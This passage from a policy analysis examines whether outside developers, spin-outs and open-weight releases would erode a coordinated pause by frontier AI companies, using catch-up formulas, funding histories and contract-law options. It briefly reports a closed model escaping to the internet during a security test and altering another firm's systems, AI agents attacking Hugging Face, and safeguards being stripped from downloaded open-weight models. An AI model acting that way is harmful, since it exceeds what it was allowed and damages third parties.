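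AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It regards the network tests as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so their real lag may be slightly shorter. It also warns that the result does not show whether open models will match the large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

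A later test suggests the hardest skills take longer to match. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested how well Moonshot's Kimi K3 could turn known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. To explain why the delay was a sacrifice, he wrote that US frontier companies are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead of Chinese models" (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). The passage describes no measurement, and "rarely more than" makes the figure closer to an upper limit than an average. It is consistent with the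 seven-month average lag since 2023.

All the measurements above use released models. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary on Anthropic's delay, cites Amodei's statement that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026. An estimate based on release dates would make Anthropic's lead look up to four months shorter than it was. Chinese laboratories now seem to keep their best models proprietary, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, so an estimate based only on published weights would make their lag look too long.

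For the strongest outside developer in late 2026, a lag of four to eight months is a reasonable planning range, and four is the cautious choice. The lag would be much shorter if one of today's signatories refused to join, since the leading US companies are, according to Amodei, rarely more than a few months apart. If that company were two months behind and did its own research, it would catch up after four months of a half-speed slowdown or two months of a full halt.

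### How much outsiders depend on the frontier

Nobody has measured d. ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to cyclists who ride close behind the leader and so face less wind. It calls this "drafting" and lists several ways in which followers benefit:

- They distil the leaders' models.
- They adopt efficiency gains that a leader has already shown to work.
- They train on the same practice environments and specialised datasets, at lower cost.
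- They read published research, and spies can steal what companies do not publish.

Distillation gets the most attention. Anthropic alleges that laboratories in China create thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of US models. It also cites a former ByteDance researcher who described distillation as a shortcut that spares laboratories from building their own data pipelines. Anthropic is an interested party because it competes with these companies and wants tighter controls on them. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese AI, accused the company of unfounded confidence in opinions "not based in fact".

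The Decoder suggested that distillation may also explain Kimi K3's weak results on attack code. A developer that trains on a stronger model's answers may reproduce its common skills more easily than its most difficult ones. If so, d is high for common skills, and a pause would best preserve the signatories' lead in the skills that are hardest to copy.

A pause affects published research only if the signatories also stop publishing. *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that restrictions on publishing research and sharing model weights would slow foreign developers more than American ones. The coordinated-pausing scheme of 2023 covered related publications, but most of the 2026 proposals do not. US developers also draw on foreign research. *America First*, a 2026 Substack essay, credits Chinese laboratories with several techniques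 that US laboratories now use.

Leading models also serve as research tools. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories use US models to speed up their own AI research. During a pause, outsiders could still use the models already on sale and would lose only the improvement that the next ones would have brought. That loss may be growing. METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier on well-specified tasks. Its researchers attributed much of the gain to help from AI, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported.

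There are three rough estimates of dependence, d. Under a full halt, outside developers would catch up in L / (1 − d), where L is their present lag, so estimates of the lag and the catch-up time together imply a value for d.

- The AI Futures Project puts the US lead at four to eight months but thinks that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted. That implies a d of between one third and two thirds.
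- ChinaTalk puts China six to seven months behind, and 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow US companies. Treating the longer figure as the time China would need to reach a frozen frontier alone, d is about one half.
- Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from computing power. It credits the US with ten times as much as China and equates that to a lead of one to two years, while noting that most advances spread quickly from one country to the other. If the real lag is six to seven months, the difference implies a d of roughly 0.4 to 0.75.

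The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk builds on the AI Futures Project's proposals and all three estimates rest on judgement. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in 2026, Gavin Leech, an independent AI researcher, tried to estimate how much different factors contributed to a single model. *America First* reproduces his rough breakdown and argues that, if it is roughly right, slowing US companies would probably slow open models elsewhere. The essay calls this argument speculation, and its author does not know how confident Leech is in the estimates. As a better measure, the essay proposes the proportion of each foreign release that derives from the public capabilities of US models, but nobody publishes this figure.

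With d at one half and a lag of six to seven months, outside developers would catch up after 12 to 14 months of a full halt, or 24 to 28 months of a half-speed slowdown. Anthropic hopes for a larger lead, and says that the US could lock in 12 to 24 months. It assumes that governments would also stop chip smuggling and China's use of data centres abroad, which a pause among AI companies would not do. An American outsider with a large research staff would probably have a lower d than a Chinese follower, and the signatories should plan for it separately.

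### More money and staff for those who stay out

A pause deprives outsiders of models to learn from, but it also makes staying out more rewarding. Production cuts have the same effect. When the leading firms in a market agree to produce less, the price rises. Smaller firms outside the agreement, which economists call the competitive fringe, get the higher price without cutting their own output, so they expand and undo part of the cut.

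How much they undo depends on their size and on how easily they and their customers can respond. If s is the outsiders' share of the market, e the percentage by which they raise output when the price rises by 1%, and c the percentage by which customers then buy less, the standard result is:

share of the cut that outsiders replace = s × e / (s × e + c)

Suppose outsiders hold 20% of the market, and each 1% rise in price leads them to raise output by 2% and customers to buy 1% less. The outsiders would then replace about 29% (0.4 / 1.4) of the output the leading firms withhold. With 40% of the market, they would replace about 44%. The outsiders' response usually grows with time, because new capacity takes years to build.

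For example, in the early 1980s OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, restricted output to support the price, while Britain, Norway and Mexico produced more. Saudi Arabia made most of the cuts, reducing its production by about two thirds between 1980 and 1985. It then gave up the cuts, and the price collapsed in 1986.

Unlike a production cut, which raises prices, an AI pause lets signatories keep selling the models they already have. If they had to devote all their computing to outside customers, as in the AI Futures Project's strictest version of a pause, the supply of existing models would increase and their price might fall, which would reduce what outside developers could earn from a similar product.

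Outsiders would also gain customers during the pause, because their products would keep improving while the signatories' did not. They already compete on price. At advertised prices, AISI's attack on the simulated network cost about $85 per run with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. As the gap in quality narrowed, more customers would find the cheaper model good enough. ChinaTalk doubts that all the revenue US companies lost would go to Chinese laboratories, and some customers could not or would not use Chinese products. A new American developer would not lose customers for that reason.

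More revenue and investment would raise the outsider's speed, which the basic formula leaves out. Let g be the extra speed, as a fraction of normal, that a pause gives an outsider through money and staff:

time to catch up = L / ((1 − d)(1 − r) + g)

With a lag of four months, a dependence of one half and signatories working at half speed, an outsider would catch up in 16 months under the basic model. If new money makes the outsider 10% faster, that falls to about 11 months. If it makes the outsider 25% faster, it falls to eight months, the same as for an outsider that does not depend on the frontier.

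Whether an outsider could buy that much speed depends on its access to chips. If ten times the computing is worth one to two years, as Astral Codex Ten assumes, then doubling an outsider's computing is worth roughly four to seven months, about as much as the whole lag. US export controls limit the chips Chinese developers can buy, and Anthropic reports that leading Chinese laboratories call the shortage of computing their main constraint. An American outsider could rent chips, including capacity that the signatories no longer needed.

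Staff may matter more than money. Some researchers joined frontier companies to build the most capable models, and if their employer stopped, they might leave for an outside developer or found their own company. They would bring knowledge of methods that outsiders would otherwise have to copy or rediscover, which would shorten the lag and make outsiders less dependent on frontier companies.

There is little evidence of these effects, because no frontier company has paused for long. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic warned investors in October 2026 that its safety measures could slow its gains relative to competitors and cost it revenue. Amodei thought that holding back Mythos had probably lost the company a significant part of its lead of several months.

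WPXI reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day the company announced its six-week delay in November. The rise is poor evidence of what investors thought of the delay, because an index provider was adding the shares to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy. The reaction to a six-week delay by one company is also weak evidence of how investors would react to a year-long joint pause.

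### Where the model fails

The formula assumes that an outsider's dependent progress slows as soon as the frontier does. A halt does not remove the models that already exist, however, and an outsider four months behind still has four months of known results to copy. Its progress should slow only gradually, as it runs out of things to learn. One way to represent this is to let the dependent part shrink with the gap:

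outsider's speed = (1 − d) + d × (current gap / L)

This gives the normal speed at the normal lag, and only the speed of the outsider's own research when the gap is zero. Under a full halt, the time to catch up becomes (L / d) × ln(1 / (1 − d)), where ln is the natural logarithm. With a lag L of four months and a dependence d of one half, catching up takes about 5.5 months instead of eight. With a lag of 6.5 months, it takes nine months instead of 13.

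For a half-speed slowdown, this version is more favourable to the signatories. With the same four-month lag and dependence of one half, the outsider still trails by about half a month after 16 months and never fully catches up, because its own research only matches the signatories' reduced speed. The basic formula may therefore overstate how long a halt can last and understate how long a moderate slowdown can last. Using the shorter figure in each case is more cautious.

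The normal pace of progress is not constant either. If outsiders doubled their speed, as Anthropic has, they would close a six-month gap in three months. They may not manage this because they have fewer chips for automated research, but a lag measured in months of past progress may not take the same number of calendar months to close.

An outside developer could close the gap almost at once by stealing the frontier model. The AI Futures Project considers US companies far from secure against a determined foreign government. The risk of theft is also an argument for a pause, since signatories that improved their security while they slowed down might end up with a larger lead over those who would steal from them. Amodei gave better protection of model weights as one of the main reasons for Anthropic's delay.

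The model also assumes that signatories slow their development, not just their releases. If they kept improving models internally but held each one back for an extra six months, their own progress would not slow, while outsiders would have nothing new to distil for six months. ChinaTalk suggests the relative balance might then hardly change, and the true US lead might even grow.

In practice, a pause would face several outside developers that differ in how far they trail the frontier and how much they rely on it for progress, and the closest may not be the first to catch up. Under a full halt, the formula gives 12 months for a developer that trails by four months and relies on the frontier for two thirds of its progress, but eight months for one that trails by six months and relies on it for a quarter. Signatories who track only model rankings could therefore misjudge which developer will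 catch up first.

The formula no longer applies once an outsider passes the signatories, because the outsider has nobody left to follow and its progress depends on its own research. Under a full halt, its speed in the model would be 1 − d at that point, but it might move faster if it had used the pause to add staff and computing power. The signatories could then start learning from the outsider, especially if it published its weights.

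The AI Futures Project expects that the US would speed up again before China took the lead. How well that worked would depend on what the signatories had kept during the pause. They could restart quickly if they had gone on buying chips and running their research teams, but catching up would be harder if their best researchers had left for the outside developer.

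## New companies and spin-outs

The catch-up formula starts from a developer that already has a model. A company founded after a pause begins matters here only if it can hire a team, raise money, find chips and train a model before the agreement ends. Many such companies are spin-outs, founded by people who left an established AI company, as Anthropic was.

### What a newcomer needs, and what a pause would free

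Researchers who leave a paused signatory would take knowledge that rarely appears in papers, such as which experiments failed and how to keep a training run of several weeks from breaking down. A pause would release staff more easily than any other resource, because an agreement between companies does not oblige employees to stay. Some of those who leave will also have money. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, and companies commonly bar staff from selling for about six months after a listing, so its employees may be able to finance their own ventures during 2027.

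**Capital.** Under the assumptions used earlier for H100 chips, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, and one of 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 690 million. Assuming a chip rents for $2 an hour, the runs cost about $140 million and $1.4 billion. With experiments added, a newcomer needs several billion dollars to train at the 10²⁷ level. Investors who expect little growth from companies that have agreed to slow down would have a reason to fund one that has not.

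**Computing.** Whether a newcomer can rent the chips that signatories no longer need depends on the cloud companies that own many of them.

A pause would free up little training data for new companies, because signatories would keep their own. New companies could still buy data from specialist suppliers or train on the outputs of models that remain on sale.

### Four companies, from founding to late 2026

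Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started the company in early 2021. They included researchers who had built GPT-3, the strongest language model of its day. The company raised about $700 million in its first two years and released its first Claude model in March 2023, after roughly 26 months. Users of the comparison site Arena soon ranked Claude second to OpenAI's GPT-4. Claude 3 Opus took first place in March 2024, three years after the founding. By then, investors had put in or promised more than $7 billion. Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that a funding round in May 2026 valued Anthropic at $965 billion. Zvi wrote in *AI #195*, an issue of a weekly newsletter, that by November OpenAI's newest model had only matched Anthropic's on Epoch's index.

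Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. He hired researchers from Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, raised about $12 billion in two rounds during 2024, and had a cluster of 100,000 H100s running in Memphis within 122 days. Grok 2 came close to the leading models in August 2024, 17 months after the founding, and Grok 3 reached the top of Arena's ranking in February 2025, after 23 months. xAI has since become part of SpaceX and fallen behind, at least in the front-end coding ranking.

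Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June. Its aims differ from those of the other companies here, as Sutskever described his team as working on "a new mountain to climb" beyond language models such as ChatGPT, according to Omni's Swedish news report *Nvidia satsar 50 miljarder på AI-startup med ny teknik*.

According to Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA*, Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion, then $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion, and in July 2026 another $5 billion from Nvidia, which also promised access to its new Vera Rubin chips. Those rounds add up to $8 billion, but Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put the total at $7 billion. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, reported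 that the company expected to have ten times as much computing power within 12 months. In late August, 26 months after its founding, the company still had no product, though Globes thought an announcement might be near.

Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines in February 2025 and raised $2 billion that July at a valuation of $12 billion. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* later cited one person who said the company was seeking at least $1 billion more at a valuation of at least $40 billion. In July 2026, the company released the first model it had trained from scratch (Thinking Machines Lab, *Inkling*, 2026). It did not claim that the model was the best available (Constantin, *Thinking Machines Inkling*, 2026).

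Thinking Machines unveiled the second generation of Inkling in November. The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters* quoted the company's own figure of 31 points on the Artificial Analysis index. That is about level with DeepSeek's and Zhipu's recent open models and just over half the leading model's October score.

| Company | Founded | Money raised | First model near the frontier | Time taken | Position in the second half of 2026 |
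|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early 2021 | About $0.7 billion by the end of 2022, over $7 billion by March 2024, with commitments | Claude, March 2023; first place with Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | About 26 months; about 3 years | At the frontier, shares on the stock market |
| xAI | March 2023 | About $12 billion in 2024 | Grok 2, August 2024; first place with Grok 3, February 2025 | 17 months; 23 months | Part of SpaceX, behind the leaders |
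| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | $7 billion to $8 billion | None by late August 2026 | More than 26 months | No product by late August |
| Thinking Machines | February 2025 | $2 billion, more under discussion | None by November 2026 | More than 21 months | 31 points against the leader's 58 |

### A newcomer needs about one and a half to three years

The two companies that reached the frontier took between 17 months and three years, depending on whether one counts their first model close to the leaders or their first in the lead. DeepSeek took about 18 months, near the lower end of that range. A Chinese hedge fund that already owned thousands of chips founded it in July 2023, and by January 2025 its R1 model matched OpenAI's o1 on many reasoning tests.

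This range covers only new developers that succeeded, and most do not. Inflection, founded in 2022, raised $1.3 billion in 2023, but Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024. Two years is therefore a fair planning figure only for a newcomer with experienced people and several billion dollars.

A pause would let new companies reach the frontier sooner, because the frontier would move more slowly or not at all. xAI's history gives a rough idea of how much sooner. Grok 2 was stronger than the original GPT-4, so if the frontier had stood still from the month xAI was founded, the company would have reached it within 17 months instead of 23. Better AI tools for research could shorten the time further, but the growing cost of a frontier training run lengthens it, especially for companies with the least money.

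Actual and proposed delays vary widely in length. Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) listed, among Amodei's legislative ideas, a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help to build its successor. The moratorium proposed in 2023 would have lasted six months. A company founded at the start of any of these delays could not reach the frontier before the delay ended.

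At half speed, an agreement would have to last two to four years to gain the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes for, and a newcomer could arrive well before it ended.

Existing companies are the more immediate concern because they have already done part of their preparation. By December 2026, Safe Superintelligence was 30 months old and Thinking Machines was 22 months old. If Safe Superintelligence gets the computing power it expects, it will have it by the summer of 2027, midway through a one-year pause that began early that year.

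### Contract terms that narrow the opening

An agreement binds only its parties, but they can make promises about companies they own, sell, buy or finance. Nobody has published the text of a pause agreement, so the terms below come from ordinary commercial contracts, applied to the companies described above.

An affiliates clause extends a signatory's promises to every company that it controls, that controls it, or that shares an owner with it. Without one, a signatory could move its training to a sister company without breaking its promises. The clause's reach depends on how it defines control. US merger rules generally treat half of the voting shares as control, and a clause that copied that test would miss large minority stakes, such as the 49% of Scale AI, a data company, that Meta bought in June 2025 when it also hired Scale's chief executive. A better clause would also count as control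 the right to appoint directors, exclusive access to a company's models, and the supply of most of its computing.

A successors clause applies when a signatory or its assets change hands. A company that is bought whole normally stays bound by its contracts, as xAI would have if it had signed before joining SpaceX. A buyer that takes only assets, such as the model weights, training code and research team, usually does not inherit the seller's promises. The agreement cannot bind that buyer directly, but it can forbid the signatory to sell, license or give away those assets unless the recipient signs first. This would also stop a signatory from moving its frontier team into a new company in which it kept only a small stake. The clause does not cover researchers who resign and take only what they remember.

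Acquired companies need their own rule because a start-up may be in the middle of a training run when a signatory buys it. The agreement has to specify whether that run must stop on the day of the purchase or may finish. Zvi noted in *AI #190* in October 2026 that Nvidia was to buy Reflection, one of the American outside developers. If Nvidia had signed a pause by then, the purchase would have brought Reflection under it. Deals like Microsoft's with Inflection, in which Microsoft paid about $650 million, mostly for a licence, and hired the people without buying the company, are harder to cover. The agreement could treat hiring most of a developer's technical staff as an acquisition.

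A signatory that bought a promising rival to stop its work could face a challenge under merger law, even if everyone involved was acting for safety reasons.

Conditions on investment could reach companies that no signatory controls. Nvidia, which signed the White House Accord, supplied $5 billion of the $7 billion to $8 billion that Safe Superintelligence has raised, and it joined the 2025 round at Thinking Machines along with AMD, Cisco and Jane Street. If signatories had been allowed to invest only in AI developers that agreed to observe the pause, Safe Superintelligence would have had to accept the limits or find well over half of its money elsewhere. In 2026 other investors might have supplied that money, and the condition would not bind venture capital funds or foreign governments.

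The condition could also create legal problems. One investor can attach terms to its own money, but several competitors that jointly refuse to finance a rival may face a claim of group boycott, meaning an agreement to shut someone out of the market. The government would have to approve the condition expressly. Nvidia might not want the condition, since it earns money from every developer that buys its chips.

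Open accession lets any developer join an agreement later on the same terms as the founders. It covers only developers willing to sign, but it weakens the complaint that the founders have formed an exclusive club. Felstead wants any legal mechanism for safety coordination to include conditions that prevent its use as cover for ordinary collusion, and open accession could be one of them.

Offering newcomers the same terms as leaders gives them a reason to join only if those terms set a common ceiling on capability, rather than an equal percentage cut in research computing. If every signatory must halve its research computing, a leader with 500,000 chips keeps 250,000 and a newcomer with 20,000 keeps 10,000, so the newcomer can never catch up by growing. Under a common ceiling, the newcomer can grow until it reaches the ceiling.

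Compliance costs can also put new companies at a disadvantage, even when every developer faces the same terms. The American Conservative reported that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. The same arrangement would use up a tenth of Thinking Machines' 2025 funding round each year. Fees that rise with a developer's research spending, or government-funded testing, would remove much of that burden.

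A form of accession that suits young companies especially well would let a start-up sign when it raises money but delay most duties until one of its models crosses the agreed level. Until then, it would have to do little more than report its large training runs and test results. Investors could more easily require this than an immediate limit, because it would demand almost nothing of the company at first. A founder who intends to overtake the signatories would still refuse to sign.

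### Why signatories cannot simply keep their staff

A pause releases people more easily than any other resource, so signatories might want to stop them from leaving for competitors. California makes this very difficult. Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code voids contracts that restrain anyone from a lawful profession, trade or business, with a few exceptions such as the sale of a company. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the state's Supreme Court refused to make an exception for narrow non-compete clauses. Since 2024 the law has also applied to clauses signed in other states, and workers can sue employers that try to enforce them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia are all headquartered in California.

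A promise among the signatories not to hire one another's staff would be worse. In 2010 the Justice Department brought a case against Google, Apple, Intel and three other technology companies over agreements not to approach each other's employees, and four of the six later paid $415 million to settle a class action by workers. Since 2016 the Department has said that it may prosecute stand-alone agreements of this kind as crimes. The promise would also block only moves between signatories, which do not harm a pause, and would leave employees free to join a start-up.

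The other legal limits on departing staff are modest. Trade-secret law forbids a researcher to take files, code or model weights, and confidentiality agreements can protect specific information. Neither prevents someone from using general skill, and California courts will not stop a person from taking a job merely because they might disclose secrets there. In Britain, where Google DeepMind has its main base, employers can often hold staff to a reasonable period of paid leave before they join a competitor, which could delay a spin-out by some months.

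Giving staff reasons to stay carries less legal risk. A signatory can offer shares that vest over several years and give researchers serious work on safety and security while training slows. It has to set these terms by itself, because agreeing on pay with the other signatories would create another antitrust problem.

### Whether newcomers should face limits at all

Critics of the companies object that limits on new firms would block the source of progress. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) argued that the next breakthroughs are more likely to come from small, unencumbered developers than from established laboratories, and that a ten-person start-up cannot staff compliance work as Anthropic can. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that fear of AI would produce rules only Anthropic could easily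 meet.

Anthropic's own history supports part of this argument. Its founders left a larger company to build what they considered a safer alternative, and five years later customers have another supplier at the frontier. If OpenAI and Google had agreed in 2021 to keep newcomers out, Anthropic would not have become that supplier. The claim about breakthroughs is harder to support. xAI rose mainly by buying chips quickly, and both it and Anthropic needed billions of dollars to reach the top. Safe Superintelligence may be better evidence if Sutskever's different approach works.

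The American Conservative adds that a pause would let the signatories cut their spending without fear that more ambitious competitors will overtake them. That is probably true for a few months. Over two or more years, the histories of xAI and DeepSeek suggest that newcomers could overtake them, unless the agreement or a later law kept those newcomers below the frontier.

Amodei replied in an August 2026 post on X that he wanted to control the pace of the best models "while not constraining those who are catching up". He said this would hurt the frontier laboratories and help their challengers, including those that publish weights. He pointed to California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI that puts its heavier duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Anthropic supported the exemption for smaller companies and says it proposed an early version. Kahn, discussing regulation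 more broadly, notes that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules, although large chains probably find the rules easier to follow.

A limit that applies only at the frontier addresses much of the objection. Small developers could train, sell and publish as before, and companies would still compete on price and service below the limit. Whoever sets the limit would have to choose the measure of size carefully, because a revenue test would exempt Safe Superintelligence, which has no product to sell.

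The critics value the chance to offer something better than the leaders do, and the limit would still remove it. Under such a rule, Grok 3 could have matched the best models but not surpassed them.

Amodei's reply also creates a problem for an agreement that binds only those who sign it. If nobody restrains developers that are catching up, more of them will reach the ceiling, and the pause will need each one to join when it gets there. A start-up could go on training unless it signed or had already accepted deferred duties when it raised money.

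## Open-weight developers and university groups

A company that downloads an open-weight model can skip most of the work that makes newcomers slow to reach the frontier. In November 2026, after 21 months of work, Thinking Machines had a model of its own that scored 31 points on the Artificial Analysis index. That month, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone could download, at 47 points and the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at 65. A start-up building on Kimi would have begun 16 points ahead of Thinking Machines.

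### Why published weights are a distinct problem

A company that sells access to a model over the internet keeps the model on its own servers, so it can close a customer's account, tighten the filters or withdraw the model. Once a company publishes the weights, anyone with enough hardware can run the model without the company's knowledge, as even companies that campaign for open weights concede. If Moonshot signed a pause, it could stop work on its next model, but it could do nothing about the copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro on other people's machines.

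Developers can also improve those copies with further training. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) describes K3.1 Pro as the earlier Kimi K3 with more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for coding, financial research and long tasks. Moonshot published K3 in July, so any other well-equipped group could have tried the same. *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, counts 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and notes that some of the largest American open releases of 2026 build on Chinese models.

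Most derived models are small adaptations that pose no threat to a pause, and hardware limits who can do more. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it takes up about 1.4 terabytes even at four bits per parameter. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so loading the model takes 18 of them, and training it takes many more. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 is easier to handle, with a minimum of 217 gigabytes, or three H100s (Cornelißen, 2026).

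Safeguards are hard to maintain once a model's weights are published. Zhipu protects GLM-5.3 by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to refuse malicious tasks, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Screening and monitoring run alongside the model, so someone who runs a downloaded copy can leave them out. Further training can also weaken the model's refusals.

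When one developer withholds a model, the delay therefore lasts only until someone releases a similar open one. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, only to trusted defenders of important software, who used their head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. About five months after that limited release, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that a model with similar skills was available to everyone. They work for Anthropic, but Zhipu's own description of the model also stresses how quickly its hacking skills had grown.

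### Current releases and the companies behind them

| Model | Developer | Country | Weights in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | China | Published in November |
| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu | China | Published on 28 August, two weeks after launch |
| GLM-5.4 | Zhipu | China | Withheld until safety work is complete, no date given |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | China | Published |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro and V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | China | Published |
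| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | France | Published in November |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | Meta | United States | Publication planned as of August |

Chinese companies make most of the strongest models on this list and have commercial reasons to give them away. Three days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July, it stopped taking new subscribers because it lacked the computing power to serve them. Publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own machines, which spreads it further than Moonshot could alone (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). A pause would strengthen the motive to publish, since customers would be looking for models that were still improving.

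US law does not govern a developer's decision to publish a model in Beijing or Shanghai, and Washington has so far not tried to block Chinese models in the United States. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters story, reported that officials were considering requiring American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, without restricting the models themselves. Moonshot might lose some customers under such a rule, but its training runs would not slow. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, but that developers lose control of their models once they publish them. The obvious chokepoint is the supply of chips. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, wrote that Zhipu had allegedly delayed releases because it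 had lost access to advanced chips.

Zhipu has also begun to delay the release of weights voluntarily. When it launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it withheld the weights, saying that the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, believed that no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Zhipu then published the weights under a licence that requires a security review from hosting companies with revenue above $10 billion. It launched GLM-5.4 on 23 November for subscribers only. Mynavi News' *「GLM-5.4」発表* (2026) reported that the weights would follow once safety measures were in place.

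Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA* questions this explanation, noting that Zhipu has raised its prices and now has a well-known product to sell. Both motives can be real. The commercial motive is less reassuring for a pause, because a company that withholds weights to earn money will publish them again when publishing is more profitable.

### When a signatory publishes weights

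Five of the six signatories of the White House Accord have also released open-weight models. Meta built its reputation in AI on the open Llama models, and Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI have each published the weights of some models. Only Anthropic has kept every model closed.

A pause on improving models would not stop a signatory from publishing one it already has. Publication would shorten the lag L in the catch-up formula for every outside developer with the hardware to use the model. If a signatory published a model two months behind the frontier, outsiders that had trailed by seven or twelve months would then trail by about two, and a full halt that might have lasted a year could last only a few months. An agreement should therefore limit the weights its members may publish, even if it has no other rules on releases.

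Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that the US government decided in August to exempt American open-weight models from its voluntary review of frontier models. Tech Policy Press objected to the exemption, citing Meta's models. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a contractor's mistake and altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2, which on the reported terms would not need the same review. If a pause agreement copied the exemption, a signatory could avoid a limit by publishing its model's weights.

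In September, Nvidia also agreed to buy Hugging Face, where Moonshot and Zhipu publish their weights. A host owned by a signatory could refuse to carry models above an agreed level, which would make them harder to find. But it could not recall copies people had already downloaded, and Chinese developers could use other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope.

Nvidia also has little reason to want such a rule, because companies that run open models buy chips. A Reuters story of 24 November, carried by HuffPost as *Huang's Return To Nvidia Brings Open-Weight AI Debate To Forefront In Washington*, quoted a White House official on the administration's "strong support" for open weights. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Trump and Vice President Vance had helped Jensen Huang return as Nvidia's chief executive partly because they saw him as the protector of American open-weight models.

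### The open letter against early restrictions

On 24 July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies signed an open letter, which Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By 3 August more than 270 organisations had joined. They want policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to give start-ups and researchers more computing power. They accept that nobody can control published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue, however, that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', and that outsiders find more faults in a model they can inspect.

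Hugging Face's response to an attack by OpenAI's agents in July supports the defence argument. The safeguards on leading American models blocked Hugging Face's staff from getting help with analysing the attack. According to the Manhattan Institute, they finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own servers.

Amodei replied in a statement Anthropic published in late July. He agreed that open weights strengthen competition and give customers control, and said he had never asked for a ban. But he disputed the claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He expects the opposite in biology, because a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while vaccines and other defences take years. The Hugging Face case supports the companies' argument about cyber defence, but it isn't evidence about biology.

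The letter does not rule out a pause on training, because the models already published would stay available. But a limit on published weights might violate the letter's request, and five of the six Accord signatories signed it: Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Reflection also signed, and they are four of the outside developers that supporters of a pause would most want to include.

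It is unclear how firmly the companies hold this position. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), published two days before the letter, reported that both companies wanted closer scrutiny of open models. An OpenAI executive had just argued that a world dominated by open models could lead to "full AI communism". OpenAI joined the letter over the following weekend, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported. A company that can support both sides within a week might accept a narrow limit as part of a larger bargain.

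### Antitrust protection in exchange for scheduled releases

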